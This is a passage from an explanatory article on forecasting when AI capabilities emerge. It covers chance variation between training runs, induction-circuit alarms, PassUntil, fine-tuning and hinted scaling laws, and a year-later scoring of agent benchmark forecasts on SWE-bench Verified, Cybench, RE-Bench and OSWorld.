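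The following invented example shows the problem. Failed runs score zero, and each forecaster trains one model at each size.

| Parameters | Chance that a run succeeds | Score if it succeeds | Average over many runs | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 5% | 60% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 million | 20% | 65% | 13% | 0% | 65% |
| 40 million | 40% | 70% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
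| 80 million | 65% | 80% | 52% | 80% | 80% |
| 160 million | 90% | 90% | 81% | 90% | 90% |

Forecaster A gets the most common result every time and announces a threshold between 40 and 80 million parameters. Forecaster B sees the ability appear, vanish and return, and may suspect a fault in the test. Neither can see the steady rise in the fourth column. Ten runs at 20 million parameters, well below A's threshold, would have produced at least one success about 89% of the time. Chance differences between runs also affect safety tests. At 80 million parameters, 35% of developers would get a model that fails, and they might wrongly conclude that this size is too small for the ability.

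Zhao and colleagues found a real threshold in model size, but it was low. Models with fewer than three layers, or fewer than two heads per layer, could not learn to handle longer numbers at all. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two heads per layer, though most runs at those sizes still failed.

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, scoring answers only as right or wrong makes smooth progress look like a jump. The 40-digit sums were scored this way, so Zhao and colleagues rescored the models by their loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, a continuous measure, and still found the two clusters.

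Chance can also produce the U-shaped curves described in the previous section. Zhao and colleagues trained models of increasing width on a counting task, with 250 seeds per size, and found that the average score first fell and then rose. The average fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded, while scores among the successful runs kept improving as width increased.

Larger models don't always learn the right rule, either. In another experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the simpler rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Models with three layers mostly scored around 70% on sentences that separate the rules. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%, because each had learned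 one rule and applied it consistently.

### Do language models vary in the same way?

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU exam questions. They repeated this with 80 different reinitialisations per setting.

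When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training mixture, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero. At 10%, the copies split into two clusters, one near zero and one at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, every copy scored about 25% or higher. The loss on the answers also formed clusters at 10%, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). The loss on ordinary training text formed one smooth cluster, so a forecaster who watched only that loss would have missed the split.

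The copies that scored near zero failed to answer in the required format. The experiment therefore shows chance variation in whether a model learns to answer multiple-choice questions, and is much weaker evidence about knowledge of the subjects. At the 10% setting, the larger, 1.5-billion-parameter model had no cluster of failing copies. But it was trained on five passes through the data, compared with two for the smaller model, so its size may not be the only reason.

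Fully trained models give more direct evidence. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared training runs of Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints, using ten random seeds at each of five model sizes. One task was to complete a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. Some runs at the smaller sizes never learned it. All ten runs at both 160 and 410 million parameters did, but at different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

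Baherwani and colleagues tracked single examples and found that the probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose abruptly between two checkpoints. The jump was therefore not caused by pass/fail scoring. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the improvement, which suggests that the rest of the model could already do the task. Different examples of the same task became solvable at different times, so when a model "learns to copy" depends partly on the example. The models all had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and the tasks were elementary.

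Average results are much steadier. *PolyPythias* (2025), which extended the Pythia family to ten seeds at five sizes, describes training as largely stable, with some exceptions. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model differed by only 0.5 points on an average of several benchmarks. But on a grammar test in the same experiment, the effect of an added training stage ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have shown harm or benefit.

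*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences between seeds on several benchmarks for models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when every run saw the data in the same order. Larger models seem to vary less between seeds in the long run. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger models grew more alike across seeds late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Chance probably matters most for abilities only just within a model's reach, which are also the ones forecasters most need to predict.

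### Forecasting the moment in one run

If runs with the same settings differ, a forecaster needs a signal to track within each run. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used the previous-token head, which forms before the induction head that depends on it. Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, with identical settings except for the seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The forecasting rule triggered an alarm when a previous-token attention score reached 0.10.

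The alarms came in almost exactly the order in which the runs acquired induction, with a *rank correlation* of 0.977, where 1 means identical order. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before induction, or about 15% of the time the runs took to acquire it. Howe used half the runs to set the width of the forecast intervals, about 300 steps, and the other 15 runs all fell inside them. A forecaster who gave every run the midpoint of the observed range would have been wrong by 875 steps at most, so the circuit improved a forecast that was already fairly good.

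A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, at 0.977, after Howe had picked the best threshold in hindsight. Its median warning was 50 steps, and in at least one run it came 25 steps too late. The loss drops sharply because induction has begun to work, so the drop comes later in runs that acquire induction later. This preserves the order of the runs but gives almost no warning. Suppose three runs acquire the ability at steps 5,700, 6,500 and 7,300. Alarms 975 steps ahead and alarms 50 steps ahead both rank the runs perfectly, but only the earlier alarms would give a developer time to act.

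The early, partial improvement in the models' copying did not predict timing (a correlation of −0.03). In this experiment, testing the models' behaviour more often would not have replaced examining their internals.

Howe fixed the rule before trying it on new runs. With a wider model and less repetition in the language, 10 of 10 outcomes fell within the forecast interval. With a new language of the same general kind, 9 of 10 did, as expected of a 90% interval.

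The rule failed when the learning speed changed. Halving the learning rate made the gap between the alarm and the ability 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to induction, about 84%. The revised rule multiplies the alarm time by 1.19 to predict the time of induction, with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. In a blind test at a new learning rate, it succeeded 5 times out of 5.

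After an alarm at step 5,500, that interval runs from step 6,105 to step 7,480. This is more than four times as wide as the original interval and nearly as wide as the spread among the first 30 runs. The five test outcomes, however, were close to the central forecast, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm time.

### When the ability never arrives

A rule that always gives a warning before an ability appears is of little use if it also gives warnings in runs where the ability never appears. To test for such false alarms, Howe built runs in which induction could not form because the model had only one layer, or had no reason to form because the training text contained no repetition. The simple rule raised no false alarms on the first 15 of these runs.

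Howe then designed a "trap" language to make the simple rule fail. In the first language, previous-token attention was useful for little except copying repeated text. In the trap language, the previous token also helped predict the next one directly, so a previous-token head was useful even where induction was not. The rule raised false alarms on all 10 blocked runs.

A combined rule, which required both the previous-token score and an early improvement in copying at the same check, raised no false alarms on those ten runs. On the ten trap-language runs that did acquire induction, it ranked them perfectly and gave a median of 1,900 steps' warning. Howe counts no false alarms for the right rule across 33 blocked runs, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

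In earlier experiments on grokking, Howe saw promising monitors fail. One gave a median warning of 10,400 steps with few false alarms, but it stopped working when the training method changed. Another seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, until a planned follow-up showed that it was mostly detecting the experimenter's changes to the training.

Howe, the preprint's sole author, logged its predictions in a public code repository instead of registering them with a third party. The per-run forecasts cover one ability in two-layer models. The previous-token head also forms first in public checkpoints of larger models from the Pythia and OLMo families, but these releases usually include only one run per configuration and too few early checkpoints to time the gap precisely.

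A company training a frontier model has the same difficulty, since it has one run and no blocked runs to compare it with. Howe suggests making blocked runs by removing the data that an ability needs. That requires knowing which data to remove, and the alarm also requires a known circuit that forms earlier. Researchers know both for induction, but they have not identified such a circuit for most of the abilities that worry developers.

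## Forecasting a skill while small models still score zero

Without a known circuit to watch, forecasters have to work from test scores, and a row of zeros gives them no trend to extend. The skill could appear in the next model or never. To get more information out of small models, researchers have kept only the problems that the models sometimes solve, allowed them thousands of attempts, fine-tuned them on the task, and shown them part of the solution.

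### GPT-4 and the problems small models could solve

In its *GPT-4* announcement, OpenAI described the model as its first large one whose training performance it had predicted accurately. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It also forecast results on part of HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions, from models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI registered the HumanEval forecast before training finished.

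For each HumanEval problem, the *pass rate* is the share of a model's attempts that succeed. OpenAI fitted this formula to the smaller models:

−(average of log(pass rate)) = α × C^(−k)

Here C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose the left-hand side is 4 for a small model and halves with each tenfold increase in compute. Over three such increases it falls from 4 to 2, 1 and then 0.5, so the typical pass rate rises from 2% to 14%, 37% and then 61%.

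The "typical" pass rate here comes from averaging logarithms, which gives great weight to hard problems. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, its typical pass rate is 9.5%, while its ordinary average is 45.5%. An accurate forecast of the typical rate can therefore leave the ordinary average uncertain.

Zero has no logarithm, so the formula works only for problems that every model in the fit solves at least once in many attempts. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, which were the closest thing in the test to a skill that had not yet appeared. It sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them, and published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

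The same report includes a trend that reversed on a task called Hindsight Neglect. In this task, models judge whether a bet was worth taking, in cases where a good bet lost or a bad one won. Among smaller models, scores fell as size increased, but GPT-4 did much better. OpenAI cited this reversal as evidence that some capabilities remain hard to predict.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) backtested a similar law on the public Pythia models, fitting it to models trained with less compute and comparing the forecast with the result for a 12-billion-parameter one. The forecasts were useful when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute, and unreliable otherwise. OpenAI didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to tell why its own forecast could span a compute gap ten times as large.

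### Sampling until an attempt succeeds

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to measure success rates that an ordinary test would record as zero. Their method, PassUntil, lets a model attempt a problem until it succeeds once or twice or reaches a large limit, such as 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, so a model that needs 20,000 attempts to succeed once has an estimated rate of 0.005%.

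Their forecasting formula is

success rate = e^(−c × N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants. This is the earlier calculation for getting every token right, with the loss per token falling as a power of model size. Taking logarithms twice turns the curve into a straight line.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on computer code and the other on code mixed with general text. They fitted the formula to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to forecast the results of a model with 2.4 billion. They first tried a single curve for each test. They then tried a separate curve for each problem, because easy problems approach 100% while hard ones are still near zero. When a hard problem had too few successes to fit a curve, they used the model's loss on the correct answer as a guide.

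| Test and training data | Actual success rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval (code and text) | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding (code and text) | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie (code and text) | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The best-known result is in the first row, where the forecast was off by 0.05% of the true value. On Emoji Movie, which asks which film a series of emojis represents, the same method's forecast was 19% too high. All four forecasts also extrapolated over only a small increase in compute. The researchers increased the training text in proportion to model size, so compute grew with the square of the size, and the largest model used only about 2.6 times as much as the next largest.

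Eight tasks asked models to pick up an unusual rule from a few examples. On three of them, the smallest one or two models still never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. A model with a success rate of one in a million would usually also score zero in that many attempts.

On the other five tasks, success rates accelerated relative to the formula, so extrapolating from the small models would have given forecasts that were too low. Hu and colleagues showed mathematically that errors compounding over several reasoning steps can't explain this. If each step follows the formula, the hardest step increasingly limits overall success, and progress slows relative to the formula. They suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task and that a faster-improving one eventually takes over. This explanation matches their curves well, but they fitted it after seeing the results, and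 each task had 20 questions.

PassUntil also doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses among four options will succeed within a few attempts whether or not it has the skill being tested.

### Fine-tuning weak models and working backwards

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took models that scored no better than chance on a task and fine-tuned them on it. Fine-tuned models started to score above chance at a lower level of general ability than models given only a few solved examples in the prompt. More fine-tuning data moved this starting point to still weaker models. They measured how the point moved with the amount of data and extrapolated back to estimate where it would be with no fine-tuning.

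They first described a score as flat up to a certain point and rising in a straight line after it:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, E the loss at which the score starts to rise, B the score before that point and A the slope. They then let E depend on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + c

where k, α and c are constants. For the forecast without fine-tuning, they set D to the number of solved examples in the prompt.

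For example, suppose k = 0.05, α = 1 and c = 1.70. Scores then start to rise at a loss of 2.15 with 8,000 fine-tuning examples, 2.00 with 400, and 1.78 with a five-example prompt. A forecaster whose models have losses between 1.9 and 2.3 could observe the first two starting points and calculate the third, which none of those models has reached.

Snell and colleagues used OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned saved checkpoints of the smallest model, fitted the formula, and used the two larger models to find the true starting points. All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats of those points. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early they could have made an equally accurate forecast.

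| Benchmark | How much more compute the first successful models used |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

These figures are based on the earliest successful forecast. On GSM8K, a forecast that used more checkpoints narrowly failed, so a developer could not have relied on the full factor of 3.9.

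An error of 0.1 nats can also correspond to a large difference in model size. On APPS, a harder test made up of programming problems, Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 scored 0.16%. Snell and colleagues forecast that scores would start to rise once loss fell by another 0.15 nats, which they estimated would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model of that size, so the forecast can't be checked against a result.

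Snell and colleagues forecast across a fourfold increase in compute, which they acknowledge is far short of OpenAI's thousandfold. But they worked from OpenLLaMA checkpoints that scored at or close to chance, while OpenAI's small models could already solve the problems in its forecast.

### Hinted scaling laws

In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (November 2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues reported forecasts across a much larger gap. They gradually made each benchmark easier until small models scored above zero, then used scores on the easier versions to forecast scores on the original.

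Their main test used Delphi, a series of open models trained with the same recipe and increasing amounts of compute. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2% of the largest model's final loss, using 300 times less compute than that model. Scores on GSM8K are much less regular. Models trained with fewer than 10^22 operations get 0.5 to 2% of the problems right, and the largest, trained with 10^23, gets 25.9%.

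Van Adrichem and colleagues gave hints in three ways, each controlled by a hint level H that is zero for the original test:

- *Truncation* puts the first part of a correct solution in the prompt. At H = 0.3 the model sees the first 30%.
- *Masking* shows the whole solution but hides randomly chosen words. At H = 0.3 it hides 70% of them.
- *Logit mixing* uses a second, stronger model as a teacher. At each step, both models assign a raw score, or *logit*, to every possible next token. The method adds H times the teacher's logits to the small model's own and picks the next token from the total.

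For truncation and masking, the researchers removed the final answer from the solution so that a model could not copy it. For Delphi, the teacher was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a correct solution in its prompt.

They found that scores rose smoothly with the hint level, even for models that scored close to zero without hints. More hints also had much the same effect as more compute. They combined the two in a single curve:

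score = max(F, B + (T − B) × σ(b₁ × log₁₀C + b₂ × H + b₃))

Here σ is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and C is training compute. F is the floor at which weak models stay, and B and T are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve. The forecaster fits F, B, T and the three b's to the small models' scores at every hint level, then sets H to zero and C to the large model's compute.

An invented example shows how the trade works. Let F and B be 0 and T be 1. Suppose the quantity inside σ is −7 for the smallest model without a hint, and that a tenfold increase in compute and 0.2 of hint each add 2 to it.

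| Compute (relative) | No hint | H = 0.2 | H = 0.4 | H = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | 27% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 5% | 27% | 73% |
| 100 | 5% | 27% | 73% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 73% | 95% | 99% |

A forecaster who has trained only the two smallest models sees only scores near zero in the "no hint" column. But the smallest model scores 5% with H = 0.4, and the next one scores 5% with H = 0.2, so adding 0.2 to H has the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. The smallest model scores 27% with H = 0.6. Since a hint of that size has the same effect as three tenfold increases, a model with 1,000 times as much compute should score 27% with no hint.

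The forecast depends heavily on that exchange rate. If a tenfold increase in compute were worth 0.22 of hint, the largest model would score 40%.

Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, earlier fitted a law that predicts task performance from training compute and the amount of context in the prompt, where the context is mostly solved examples. They multiplied the two effects, so a model with too little compute gains little from a longer prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues instead add the effects inside the S-curve, so a hint can make up for missing compute.

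### How accurate the hinted forecasts were

Van Adrichem and colleagues used logit mixing to forecast the largest Delphi model's GSM8K score within 3 percentage points. They fitted their curve to models trained with at most 10^20 operations, a thousandth of the largest model's compute. An ordinary S-curve, fitted to the same models' scores without hints, gave a forecast 13 points too low. Adding models trained with up to 10^22 operations only reduced the error to 12 points.

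The researchers also tested models from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and on AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. For these they averaged the truncation and masking forecasts. Across all model families and benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 points for the ordinary curve.

Part of this difference arises because an S-curve fitted only to scores near zero can be badly wrong. On AIME, the ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted almost 100% for the largest, which scored 12%. The hinted forecast missed by 3 points. Always predicting zero would have missed by only 12 points for that model and by about 23 for the largest Gemma-3 model. Hinting clearly beats always predicting zero too, but by a smaller margin than it beats the ordinary curve.

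Averaging helped because the two methods made opposite errors. On Delphi, when the target had more than about ten times the compute of the fitted models, masking alone gave forecasts that were much too low and truncation alone gave forecasts that were much too high. Such errors may not cancel on another task. Truncation also did little to help weak models. Delphi models below 10^22 operations scored at most 12% even when given the whole solution except the answer.

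Chance differences between training runs greatly affected forecast accuracy. When Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged three random seeds at every compute level except the highest, logit mixing had an average error of 3.3 points across nine choices of which models to fit. With the original single seed at each level, the average error was 10.2 points. Most developers train one model at each size, so they should probably expect an error closer to 10.2 points.

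Hints are useful for forecasting only if they raise a better model's score more than a weaker model's. Suppose an evaluator gives the model the right answer with probability H and otherwise lets it work alone. Every model that scores zero without help will then score H, so the easier test can't distinguish a model close to succeeding from one that is far from it.

The three hint methods mostly do this. In a separate experiment on seven models with AIME scores from 0.06% to 0.81%, one truncation-hinted attempt per problem ranked the models about as accurately as five ordinary attempts. But logit mixing failed in one model family, Qwen2.5. At moderate hint levels, the small models scored higher than the large ones because their own predictions were less confident, so the teacher overrode them more often.

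### Proxy measures and learned forecasts

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, had models read solutions written by an expert (a person or a stronger model) instead of solving problems themselves. At each token they recorded measures such as whether the expert's next token was among the model's five most likely predictions. These measures can improve long before the model can produce a solution.

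Patel and colleagues built 80 such measures and chose the one whose trend extended best on early data. From the early checkpoints of one 7-billion-parameter model, they forecast its scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks after about 18 times as much training. The typical error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. However, the chosen measure gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. On hard reasoning tests, they extrapolated only the measures, not the scores. They extrapolated only within single training runs, so their results are weaker evidence about larger models than the Delphi result.

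Hu, Pan and colleagues (*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, 2026) trained a small neural network to extend score curves, using 9,504 curves from public training runs. The network uses the first 20% of a run to predict the rest. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-curve, even though the researchers gave the S-curve the model's true future loss. The network's 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the outcomes.

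About nine-tenths of the improvement came from learning from past score curves. The network should therefore do best on skills that develop as earlier ones did. All 66 tasks are classification tasks, where a model can score above zero by guessing from a fixed set of answers, so the results don't show how the network would handle a run of zeros on open-ended problems.

### Skills that never arrive

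Nearly all of these tests used skills that did appear. Snell and colleagues chose four benchmarks on which larger open models had already risen above chance. In their main comparison, Van Adrichem and colleagues left out any model family in which every model scored zero, because they considered forecasts for those families trivial.

Tests in which the small and large models all score zero would be trivial for someone who always predicts zero, but not for a method designed to predict success. If the method forecasts 15% for the large model, that is a false alarm. Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 on HLE come close to such a test, because their scores stay between about 2% and 4% at every size. Van Adrichem and colleagues plot those forecasts in an appendix but do not report a false alarm rate.

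The formulas make false alarms likely for some tasks. Snell's formula always predicts a loss at which scores will start to rise. In the hinted law, the small models' scores with strong hints largely determine the upper limit T, and the formula assumes that enough compute can replace any hint. That assumption may fail for a problem that depends on one unusual idea. A small model might finish the solution easily once a hint supplies the idea, while a model with 1,000 times the compute might never think of the idea without the hint.

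Testing for this would require blocked runs like Howe's. For example, researchers could train a series of models on text that excludes some subject, confirm that even the largest model fails a test on that subject, and check what they would have forecast from the smaller models.

The methods also assume that the large model will differ from the small ones only in scale. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of public models to estimate the score that the best models reach at a given level of pretraining compute. Between mid-2024 and early 2025, that score hardly changed on four of six benchmarks but kept rising on a set of hard mathematics problems. GSM8K and AIME also test mathematics, so a forecast made from this year's small models may be too low for a large model trained next year with better methods.

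### Skills that no model has yet

Hints require a known solution, a stronger model or both. For AIME and HLE, van Adrichem and colleagues had models from Anthropic and OpenAI write the solutions. They kept only 176 of the 2,500 HLE questions, partly because they had to be able to generate a correct solution to each one. In effect, they were forecasting weaker models' results with help from models that already had the skill.

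A developer at the frontier could not do this for a task that no existing model can solve. It would need solutions written by people. These exist for many tasks that worry developers, such as attacks on known software flaws, but not for unsolved problems. Logit mixing, the most accurate method on Delphi, also needs a teacher that divides text into the same tokens as the small models. When the teacher was a model from the same family, with the solution in its prompt, the forecasts were generally poor. The researchers suggest that hints could also work for agents, by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish it, but they have not tested this.

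Snell's fine-tuning method has a similar requirement, since it often needs a few hundred solved examples. PassUntil needs only an automatic way to recognise success, but it becomes expensive when success is rare because it then takes many attempts. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at AISI's simulated network attack costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. At that price, 100,000 attempts would cost at least $300 million.

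## Agent benchmark forecasts from early 2025, scored a year later

A developer can fit curves to its own small models because it knows how much compute went into each one. Outsiders rarely know this about commercial models, but they know each model's release date and user ratings. In February 2025, a research team used these to forecast benchmark scores for AI *agents*, models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. A few weeks earlier, a survey had asked several hundred people to forecast the same benchmarks. Both sets of forecasts were for about a year ahead.

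The survey covered all four of these benchmarks, and the research team covered the first three:

- *SWE-bench Verified* has 500 problems taken from real Python software projects. The model must change the code so that a set of hidden tests passes.
- *Cybench* has 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional-level competitions. The fastest human teams needed between 2 minutes and 25 hours per task.
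- *RE-Bench* has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 matches an expert's reference solution. Higher scores are possible.
- *OSWorld* has about 370 everyday computer tasks, such as filling in a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts.

### From release date to rating to score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast in two steps. They first fitted a straight line to predict a model's *Elo rating* from its release date. The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. They then fitted the usual S-curve for benchmark scores, with the rating as the measure of capability. The line uses only *frontier* models, those that no earlier model had beaten. The S-curve uses every model with a rating, which assumes that frontier models follow the same curve as the rest.

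For example, suppose the best rating rises by 100 points a year, the S-curve's steepness is 0.02, and a model rated 1,350 scores 50%.

| Date | Best rating | Forecast score |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 1,300 | 27% |
| July 2025 | 1,350 | 50% |
| January 2026 | 1,400 | 73% |
| July 2026 | 1,450 | 88% |

The release date has no effect of its own. It stands in for everything that tends to improve over time, including compute and algorithms.

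The S-curve comes from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They compared about 100 public models instead of training new ones, and found that a few underlying numbers account for most of the differences in benchmark scores. In their account, model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those numbers. They could also use simpler tests without tools to predict how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents. But their method requires testing some models from a new family before predicting the rest. Pimpale and colleagues started from the release date so that they could forecast models that did not exist yet.

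A model's chat-based rating is an imperfect guide to its performance as an agent. In Pimpale and colleagues' data, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost identical ratings (1,285 and 1,284), but GPT-4o scored 21% on SWE-bench Verified and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33%.

### The backtest

Pimpale and colleagues tested six versions of their method on 38 models and six benchmarks, which covered skills such as mathematics, expert knowledge and following instructions. They divided the models into four groups by release date. They fitted each version to the first group and forecast the second, then to the first two and forecast the third, and so on.

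The versions started from either compute or release date. Some went straight to the score, and others went through the Elo rating or through a *principal component*, a weighted sum of a model's results on other benchmarks that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. The table gives each version's typical error for frontier models in percentage points. (It is a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large errors.)

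| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The principal component gave the best results, but it requires scores on several benchmarks, which many frontier models lacked. Almost all of them had Elo ratings, so Pimpale and colleagues used the Elo version, which was second best, for their real forecasts.

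The 9.5-point error probably understates the uncertainty in those forecasts. Some test periods were only two months long, while the real forecasts extended about eleven months ahead, and none of the six benchmarks tested agents.

### Two levels of elicitation

Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. Each attempt could use at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in this scaffold and 62.2% in the best public scaffold for that model.

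They therefore made two forecasts for January 2026. The *low-elicitation* forecast used only results from their own scaffold and came to 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench. The *high-elicitation* forecast added the best scores from public leaderboards and came to 87% and 66%. They expected agents with simple scaffolds to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified nearly two years after agents with the best scaffolds.

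Only the high-elicitation forecasts can be compared with the record scores of late 2025, because developers tune their set-ups to get those scores. Checking the low-elicitation forecasts would require running the original scaffold on newer models.

The high-elicitation curve could be too steep because it mixes results from many scaffolds. If the newer models in the data also had better scaffolds, part of the curve's rise would come from the scaffolds rather than the models.

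### The survey

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) described a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, recruited most of the 421 respondents through social media and its newsletter. For each benchmark, respondents read a description with current scores and human results, then forecast the best score by 31 December 2025, with the option of adding an 80% interval.

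The forecasters differed from the general public. According to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. It was a *reasoning model*, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and its reported scores on several tests were far above earlier ones. Forecasts generally became more optimistic after the announcement.

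### Forecasts and outcomes

| Benchmark | Best score given in the survey | Statistical forecast | Survey median | Best score by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 (five of seven tasks) |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | none | 60% | 72.6% |

On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the statistical forecasts missed by 6 and 16 points, and the survey medians by 7 and 20. Two benchmarks are too few to show that one approach is better. The similarity of the errors is more informative, since both approaches were too high on the first benchmark and too low on the second. (The survey median was also almost exact on FrontierMath.)

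Among respondents who gave 80% intervals, 87% had the SWE-bench Verified result inside their interval, and 70% had the Cybench result inside theirs. Because everyone was forecasting the same two numbers, these percentages are much weaker evidence of calibration than the same coverage across many separate questions would be.

Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy on these benchmarks between people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 and people who expected it later. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that several of its own staff did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast. Two of them did worst on RE-Bench and one did worst on SWE-bench Verified, in each case because they forecast too much progress.

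### RE-Bench and OSWorld

The statistical method's worst apparent failure is the gap between its forecast of 0.73 and the result of 1.13 on RE-Bench, but the two figures come from different tests. The dates do match, since the forecast was for January 2026. Pimpale and colleagues did not expect a score of 1 until about December 2026.

The 1.13 comes from Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google left out two of the seven tasks because they required internet access. It gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each remaining task and counted the best one for most tasks. If Gemini 3 Pro had scored zero on both missing tasks, its average over all seven would have been 0.81, still above the statistical forecast but well below the survey's 1.1. Epoch AI points out that other models from late 2025 might have scored higher than Gemini.

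The two forecasts also had different starting points. Pimpale and colleagues used METR's scores, the highest of which was 0.51, and METR had put little effort into elicitation. The survey cited a best score of 0.61, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached with the best of 128 half-hour attempts. The 0.73 forecast was therefore a low-elicitation forecast, and some of the gap between it and Google's result reflects extra attempts rather than a year's progress.

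The OSWorld comparison is weaker still. According to Epoch AI, an update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. Respondents made their 60% forecast before the update, and the 72.6% score came after it. In February 2026, a correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 changed every mention of "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified".

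### Why both forecasts for Cybench were too low

The 82% on Cybench was the average single-attempt success rate of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic tested on 39 of the 40 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about two months earlier, had scored 60%. If the forecasts had been for October instead of the end of the year, they might have looked very accurate.

The forecast error may be larger than the table shows, because Anthropic later found that its grading had marked some correct answers as wrong. *Cybench*, a web page that transcribes Anthropic's corrected chart, gives 89% for Opus 4.5. But the corrected figure covers only 35 tasks, so better grading may not explain the whole increase.

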